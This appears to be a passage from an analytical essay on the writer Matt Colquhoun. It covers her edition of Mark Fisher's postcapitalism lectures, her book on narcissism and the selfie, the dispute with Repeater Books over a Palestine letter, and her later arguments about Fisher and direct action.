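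Fisher gave the first lecture on 7 November 2016, the day before Donald Trump's election, and asked whether people really want anything beyond capitalism. Louise Mensch, a former Conservative MP, had mocked the Occupy protesters for opposing capitalism while enjoying its coffee and phones. Fisher thought the left needed a better answer than telling people to give these things up. He liked the word "postcapitalism" because it suggested a victory that would come through capitalism, starting from where people are. Drawing on Paul Mason, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, he described a society in which automation had eliminated most work. A student asked whether a universal basic income would cause inflation, and the class laughed when Fisher said he didn't really know anything about economics.

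Alexander Billet describes the rest of the course in *Postcapitalist Desire by Mark Fisher*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The second lecture was on Herbert Marcuse's *Eros and Civilization* (1955), which argues that modern technology has made much of the self-denial of working life unnecessary. Fisher paired it with a 1979 essay by the feminist critic Ellen Willis, who looked back on the counterculture's attempts to live outside the family and found that little of them had survived.

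In the third, Fisher turned to how people come to want something different. György Lukács had argued in 1923 that workers, because of their place in production, can come to see that people made the social order. Sixty years later the philosopher Nancy Hartsock made a similar argument about women and their work. Fisher called Lukács's notoriously difficult text "trippy", meaning that a group which understands its position begins to see a different world without drugs.

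In the fourth lecture, Fisher asked why the workers and the counterculture of the 1970s never joined forces. His source was *Stayin' Alive*, Jefferson Cowie's history of the American working class in that decade. Miners, car workers and letter carriers were rebelling over their lack of control at work, but most union officials sneered at hippies, and many backed the war in Vietnam. Recession and factory closures followed. Fisher wondered what would have happened if demands for better work had grown into demands for the end of work. He also described Trump's politics as "class without class consciousness", in which being working class is an identity and no longer a position from which to change anything.

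The fifth, on Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* (1974), made all this harder. Lyotard, who later called it his "evil book", suggested that workers get some enjoyment out of their own exploitation. If so, raising their consciousness might not be enough, because they could understand their position and still want to stay in it. Fisher and his students struggled with the text, and the course ended there. According to the syllabus, Fisher planned to cover Salvador Allende's Chile next, where the government built a computer network to help run industry before the coup of 1973. Later weeks would have covered the change from factory work to information work, then Italian autonomism and xenofeminism, a feminism that embraces technology.

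Colquhoun kept the students' questions and interruptions in her transcripts, and printed the full syllabus and the course's playlist of songs about hating work. People assumed that the plan of *Acid Communism* was lost when Fisher died, but in her introduction she argues that it survived because the course followed much of the same route. She also explains why Fisher, who used to be scathing about hippies, had come round to psychedelia. She says he had disliked a narrow idea of it, and now used the word for any experience that changes what people think is possible.

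Billet accepts most of this and thinks the book is probably the closest anyone will get to a complete outline of *Acid Communism*. But a reading list shows what Fisher wanted to discuss, not what he would have concluded, and two-thirds of the lectures are missing. Billet admits he finishes with the same questions he began with, chiefly how anyone finds a way out of capitalism if it has no outside. He looks for his own answer in the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, which took place after Fisher's death.

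Other reviewers enjoyed the unfinished quality. Adam Harper, in an ArtReview piece quoted on Colquhoun's page for the lectures, liked how democratic the classes were, and repeated Fisher's apology for talking too much in the first one. In *The Last Monday On Earth*, published in The Quietus, Enrico Monacelli thought that the surviving fragment of *Acid Communism* had given people an excuse to simplify Fisher, and valued the lectures for making that harder.

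The lectures have been translated more widely than *Egress*, into Spanish, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Arabic. The 2023 German edition is titled *Sehnsucht nach dem Kapitalismus*, "longing for capitalism", which is closer to Lyotard's worry than to Fisher's hope. Colquhoun had not meant the lectures as an addendum to *Egress*, and she was surprised when they became a kind of prelude to it, since readers with no connection to Goldsmiths could now see what the mourners had lost.

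### Narcissus in Bloom

Some readers had called *Egress* self-indulgent. Colquhoun told Jordan that her next book was partly an indirect reflection on all that "I", and also a return to photography, the first subject to interest her. *Narcissus in Bloom: An Alternative History of the Selfie* came out on 8 August 2023, according to NetGalley. She argues that there is more than one kind of narcissism, and that powerful people admire themselves as they are, while others look hard at themselves because they are in pain or want to become someone else.

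Colquhoun published the whole introduction online in *Politics and the Self* (2025). She begins with Ovid, whose Narcissus will live to old age only if he never knows himself. Other people admire his beauty from a distance, and he is lonely. When he sees his reflection, he falls in love, realises that he can never reach what he loves, beats his chest and wastes away, and a flower grows where he died. Colquhoun reads this as a story of someone trying to get out of himself. The reading is attractive, but she plays down the parts of the poem that don't suit it. Ovid mentions the young man's pride, and the goddess Nemesis inflicts his fate as a punishment after a rejected admirer prays for it.

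Her discussion of Freud is better supported. The psychiatrist Paul Näcke had used "narcissism" in 1899 for what he considered sexual perversions, including homosexuality. Freud saw it in many other conditions too, and compared the narcissist to a man with toothache, whose whole soul is in the hole in his molar, because people in pain find it difficult to think about anything else. Colquhoun thinks that people who complain about a "narcissism epidemic" today ignore this and seldom ask what is hurting the narcissists.

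Her main example in the introduction is a 2006 picture of Britney Spears and Paris Hilton. Literary Hub published an extract from the introduction as *Who Really Invented the Selfie*. In 2017 Hilton tweeted that she and Spears had invented the selfie eleven years earlier. People replied with older selfies by George Harrison, Buzz Aldrin and a young Colin Powell. Mark Marino, who taught a class on selfies in California, told the New York Times that the first photographic self-portrait dated from 1839, but that Hilton might have meant she and Spears had done something new with the form.

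Colquhoun takes up this suggestion. Photographers followed Spears everywhere and sold the pictures to magazines that mocked her. In the selfie, for once, she and a friend decided how she looked. A court later gave her father and others control of her affairs, which she regained only in 2021. In the meantime, fans studied her Instagram posts for signs of distress. Colquhoun therefore sees the 2006 selfie as an early attempt by Spears to picture a freer version of herself.

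Much of this is hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew about the court case, and a snapshot of two friends on a night out would look the same whether or not one of them longed to be free. Colquhoun does have some support from the time in Spears's 2007 single "Piece of Me", about a media industry that wants to tear bits off her. Colquhoun's suggestion that phones might not have front cameras without this selfie is much weaker, because manufacturers were already selling phones with front cameras for video calls in 2003. She also says Aldrin took his selfie on the moon, but he took it in orbit in 1966, three years before he reached the moon.

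The first half of the book is about painters, from Albrecht Dürer through Caravaggio to Rembrandt, and the second is a queer history of photography that includes Hervé Guibert. Colquhoun told Jordan that the self-portrait as we know it appeared about a century before Descartes and the liberal philosophers developed the modern idea of the self. In her view, artists were the first to picture the individual, as something unstable, and philosophers later defined it more firmly.

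She then extends the idea from individuals to political movements. Commentators had accused both white nationalists and Black Lives Matter of "collective narcissism", a term from the psychologist Agnieszka Golec de Zavala. To her own surprise, Colquhoun agrees with the conservative writer Rod Dreher that the label can be used to dismiss any group's grievances. She still applies the term to Black Lives Matter, but in a good sense. In her account, Black Americans kept seeing people like themselves killed on video, and like Narcissus they could not bear the image and wanted to change it.

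The comparison is moving, but Colquhoun did not need it to defend the movement. By Golec de Zavala's definition, collective narcissists demand privileges rather than equal rights, so a campaign for equal treatment by the police does not qualify. Colquhoun accuses her of treating both sides alike but does not address this distinction between them.

Colquhoun now regrets presenting the book as a history of the selfie, because she thinks people take it for something trivial. She said so in March 2025 while arguing with the journalist Ash Sarkar, who had written that the self is a dead end for social change and that Narcissus shows where too much interest in one's reflection leads. This reminded Colquhoun of Christopher Lasch, the American historian whose *The Culture of Narcissism* (1979) attacked modern self-absorption. She cited the German Peasants' War of the 1520s as a counterexample, arguing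 that the rebels could not have acted as a group without the new idea of the individual that came with the Renaissance and Protestantism.

The responses on Colquhoun's page for the book are warm, as one would expect of a selection by the author. Michael Waugh, who found it more purposeful and universal than *Egress*, also had a connection to her, since he taught at the university where she was doing her doctorate. Leah Hennessey's review in the first issue of The Whitney Review of New Writing is more independent and much funnier. She compared the meeting of Spears and Hilton to a particle collision, and summarized the book as advice to blame material conditions instead of the selfie. Spanish and Italian translations have appeared, and a Ukrainian one is on the way.

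In October 2024 the book became an exhibition at the Ffoto Cymru festival. Ffotogallery's *Narcissus In Bloom* describes more than sixty selfies and self-portraits, which Colquhoun chose from an open call and hung along a library corridor at the University of South Wales in Cardiff. The method recalls her housemate's open exhibition from their student days. It also suited the argument better than Spears and Hilton had, since most people who take selfies aren't pursued by paparazzi.

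## What has Colquhoun done since the break with Repeater?

By the time the Cardiff exhibition opened in October 2024, Colquhoun had more or less given up on Repeater. She said so publicly on 7 March 2025 in *The End of Repeater / Zer0?*, writing that she had no intention of publishing there again and had spent most of the past year mourning "this loss of an intellectual home". Three days later, on the fifth anniversary of *Egress*, she asked readers to boycott Repeater's owner, Watkins Media, and not to buy her books.

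In *Tariq Goddard leaves Repeater Books*, Colquhoun (2024) recalls sending a rough draft of *Egress* in 2019 to Tariq Goddard at Repeater, Fisher's friend and publisher. She decided that if he turned it down, she would not try another publisher. Goddard replied that he had "sort of been expecting" to hear from her. She later edited and proofread other people's books for him.

Goddard and Fisher had founded Repeater in 2014 with five others, including Etan Ilfeld, who owns Watkins Media, according to Repeater Books. Goddard had also started Zer0 Books, the imprint that published *Capitalist Realism*. Watkins has owned both Repeater and Zer0 since 2021.

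### The Publishers for Palestine letter

On 3 November 2023, Publishers for Palestine (2023), an international group of people in publishing, published a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and invited others to sign it. Repeater and Zer0 signed, but their names soon came off the list. Goddard left the following July. In her boycott post, Colquhoun accuses Watkins of having "decimated the imprint's core team of staff" over the decision to sign. She also accuses the owners of investing in Israeli AI start-ups and suppressing dissent at the imprint about Israel's war.

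She sent readers to *Crossing the Line*, by Sereptie, for the details. Sereptie is a member of the podcast Acid Horizon and had run the two imprints' YouTube channel. Sereptie describes a phone call in early November 2023 in which Ilfeld insisted that the imprints withdraw their support. Goddard told Sereptie that Ilfeld had made the same demand three days earlier, and former staff said it came up again at a company meeting. By this account, the names came off despite objections from Goddard and his team.

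The company gave a different reason for Goddard's exit. In The Bookseller's *Tariq Goddard steps down as publisher of both Zer0 Books and Repeater*, a spokesperson for Collective Ink (formerly John Hunt Publishing, where Zer0 began) said Goddard was taking time out after seventeen years as a publisher to write a novella and a work of non-fiction. The spokesperson did not mention the letter or any losses.

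Early in 2025, Daniel Tutt, another Repeater author, wrote that the imprint had suspended commissions, and cited its owner as saying that it had been losing about £200,000 a year. Rhyd Wildermuth, whose book *Here Be Monsters* Repeater had published in 2023, repeated the figure in *What Happened to Repeater?* and blamed Goddard's management. In December 2023, forty people came to hear Wildermuth at a London book fair and found no copies left to buy. He believes that the people who ran Repeater's social media disliked his book and kept it off their channels. He had also heard that Goddard decided to sign the letter and that a staff vote later reversed the decision.

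*Leaving Watkins* (Adams, 2025), a statement that Colquhoun hosted on her blog in December, contradicts the story about losses. Tristam Adams had been editor-in-chief of Zer0 since 2021 and also edited for Repeater. According to Adams, both imprints were financially healthy when Watkins dismissed Goddard, and the trouble began when the owner objected to an open letter supporting Palestine. Managers first told staff that they had no plans to stop publishing, then that Repeater would commission nothing new, and later that they would mothball it. In October 2025 Watkins began requiring the owner's approval for Adams's commissions. Adams spent one more month getting as many books as possible into production, then resigned.

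The owner's opposition to the letter is the best-supported claim. Sereptie heard about it directly from Ilfeld, Adams agrees, and a staff vote could easily have followed the owner's objection. It is less clear whether Goddard lost his job because of it. He left eight months later, his statement gave no clear reason, and Adams admits to speculating about the owner's motives. Tutt's evidence for the losses is what Ilfeld told him, while Adams's evidence against them includes what managers told the staff. Neither provides financial accounts. Both explanations could be true, since an owner who disliked the letter might have had less patience with losses.

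### What the boycott meant for her books

A week after her first post, Colquhoun (2025) gave a fuller account of her own position in *The Faceless (Part Three)*. She thought Tutt imagined that she had power at Repeater. She said she had only ever been a freelancer without a contract, checking punctuation and grammar, and that Watkins paid her small royalties every six months on two of her books and none on *Postcapitalist Desire*. She also objected to a recent statement by Watkins, which she thought misused Repeater's slogan, "We are alive and we don't agree", and to the company's insistence that the imprint had failed economically.

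Tutt had presented the quarrel as class politics against left-liberal censorship. Colquhoun answered with an argument about class that borrows from Paul Gilroy's *The Black Atlantic*. Gilroy criticises people who think there is one authentic way to be black, but also those who call race a construct and then forget how much power it still has. Colquhoun thinks the left makes similar mistakes about class when it treats being working class as a set of tastes and jobs, instead of a relation to the people who own things. She also cites the Marxist writer Tithi Bhattacharya, who counts any movement that challenges the power of capital as class struggle, even if it isn't about wages. On this view, the staff who signed the letter were workers in a dispute with their boss, whose side Tutt had taken.

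This is a good answer to the idea that Palestine was a distraction from class, but not to Wildermuth's complaint about his book, because people in a dispute with their employer can still treat an author badly.

The boycott was awkward for Colquhoun because it covered some of her own work. *Egress* was already hard to buy, and she thought a corrected edition unlikely while Watkins held the rights. According to her boycott post, the company also held the rights to Fisher's work, so readers who followed her advice would have to stop buying the lectures she had edited. In *About*, Colquhoun still lists her introductory essays for reissues and translations of Fisher's books among her main work. In *The Faceless*, she said she would rather see everything "disseminated freely online".

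Watkins has kept the imprints going. Nine months after her call for a boycott, Colquhoun wrote in her introduction to Adams's statement that both imprints had continued to "stagger on". Adams said that Watkins was still selling rights to the older books around the world.

### The doctorate and the Canary

In *A Wolf in the Throne Room*, a blog post from May 2026, Colquhoun sounded less sure of finishing her doctorate than she does in the biography on her site. Her funding had stopped at the end of March, and the manuscript she had submitted in February needed a lot of corrections. She no longer had time to make them because she had taken a new job to pay the bills. The thesis, about 100,000 words long, was meant to be about Deleuze, but she had spent most of four years trying to understand Lacan, whom she had intended to give only a minor place. She did not know what she would do with the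 thesis, since she had lost Repeater and did not want to move closer to academia by publishing with an academic press.

One chapter is about Lacan's "four discourses", patterns of authority and speech that bind people together. In the "university discourse", authority takes the form of supposedly neutral knowledge instead of a master's orders. Colquhoun hears this in Labour politicians who dismiss their opponents as "sectarian". Drawing on the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, she also sees it in universities that turn their critics into course material. The Ccru now appears throughout academia, and lecturers have taught her own work too.

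She compares Lacan's scheme with one Fisher sketched for the internet in 2009. Fisher's troll sneers at other people's commitments and avoids having any. His "grey vampire" is charming but lives off other people's enthusiasm. Fisher preferred to be a fan. Colquhoun is happy to be one too, though people have often tried to shame her for being a fan of his. She complains that readers of "Exiting the Vampire Castle" apply the vampire only to their enemies, when Fisher thought academics like himself were in danger of becoming both vampires and trolls. Wildermuth's essay on Repeater is a fair example, because he calls his opponents vampires. Colquhoun admits she sees bits of all these figures in herself.

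At the Canary she commissions guest articles and also writes. In a May 2026 article, she discusses new discrimination guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, and how it affects trans people. She begins with the experience of approaching public toilets while gender-nonconforming and groaning that it is "time to do 'gender'".

She has also kept giving talks. Her own list for 2025 includes an evening on *Flatline Constructs* at Housmans, a radical bookshop in London, and a salon run by The Wire, the magazine she had sent her angry letter to five years earlier.

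### Fisher on direct and indirect action

Colquhoun has become less patient with the nostalgic side of Fisher's reputation. On 28 May 2026 the White House used part of a track by Boards of Canada, a duo known for sampling old public broadcasts, in a promotional video. Fans were furious. Colquhoun thought the choice made sense, since anyone can use nostalgia, and she quoted Alex Williams's old charge that hauntology was a "cowardly move". But she still judged the duo's new album, *Inferno*, by Fisher's standard. He had admired the record label Ghost Box for being uncanny. She found *Inferno* merely pleasant, and joked that Trump had unsettled the duo's fans more than the duo had.

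The next day she spoke at the Institute of Contemporary Arts, at an event on the "broken economy" with the economist Ann Pettifor and the artists Hilary Powell and Daniel Edelstyn. She discussed what Fisher would have done about it. He is famous for diagnosing capitalist realism, but she argued that he had spent almost a decade working on a remedy, mostly outside his books.

Her main source is a blog post that Fisher wrote after Labour lost the 2015 general election. He thought people put up with neoliberalism without believing in it, because it no longer looked like politics. He listed tactics for making it political again, including talking to opponents and building "hub struggles" like the miners' strike, around which other causes could gather. The seventh was "logistical disruption". Capitalists can wait out most protests, he argued, but they respond when someone threatens their supply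 lines. He expected the authorities to respond with anti-terrorism laws, which Colquhoun finds prescient. Yet he also wrote that direct action, though crucial, "will never be sufficient". The left had to act indirectly too, by "generating new narratives, figures and conceptual frames". Colquhoun argues that a movement has to interrupt both the logistics that keep capital moving and the stories that spread its ideology.

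She took the phrase "indirect action" from another Fisher essay, "Indirect Action: Some Misgivings About Horizontalism". Horizontalists try to organise without leaders. Fisher thought the Occupy movement, which camped in financial districts in 2011, relied on people acting together on the spot because it had lost faith in slower, indirect work. He noticed that everyone in the arts now used the word "curate", but nobody believed in what it implied, "the linking of management with care and authority".

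Colquhoun believes the pro-Palestine movement has solved Occupy's problem. The arms trade seems abstract and far away until someone finds a British factory that makes weapon parts. In her account, direct and indirect action reinforce each other, as investigative journalists identify such places, activists disrupt them, footage spreads online, and some viewers start doing their own research. She approves of activists who smash up factories, and thinks Fisher would have been "hugely pleased" by the left's new militancy about logistics.

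The 2015 post supports much of this. Fisher recommended disrupting logistics and said that new narratives were needed alongside it, but he did not say what form the disruption should take. His example of a hub struggle was a strike, in which workers withdraw their own labour, and we cannot tell from the passages Colquhoun quotes what Fisher would have thought of outsiders damaging a factory.

A third essay she quotes, "Politics Beyond the Street", is harder to reconcile with her argument. Fisher argues there that because capital is abstract, successful action against it "must therefore be of an indirect sort", which goes further than calling direct action insufficient. Colquhoun would reply that capital takes a physical form in a factory, where people can act against it directly. That is true of a particular supply chain, but stopping one company's shipments leaves capital in general much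 as it was. Fisher also wanted to replace the "machineries of mediation", whereas the videos Colquhoun praises circulate on social media platforms owned by big companies. Earlier the same month, she had written that she no longer saw any positive value in the internet.

Fisher's complaint about Occupy could apply to this movement too. Colquhoun admires its diversity and the way one person may be an artist, a journalist and an activist at once. That sounds fairly horizontal, and she does not say who in it has the authority Fisher thought the left was afraid of. The movement does have a more definite target than Occupy. Her evidence that it is winning is that Palestinian solidarity has never been more popular and that the government has reacted so harshly. The popularity is some evidence, but governments also react harshly to movements that go on to lose.

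The talk also seems hard to reconcile with her earlier view that accelerationism offers no strategy. At the ICA, she called Fisher's belief that a movement must use the new communication networks his "accelerationist view" and recommended a tactic from his numbered list.
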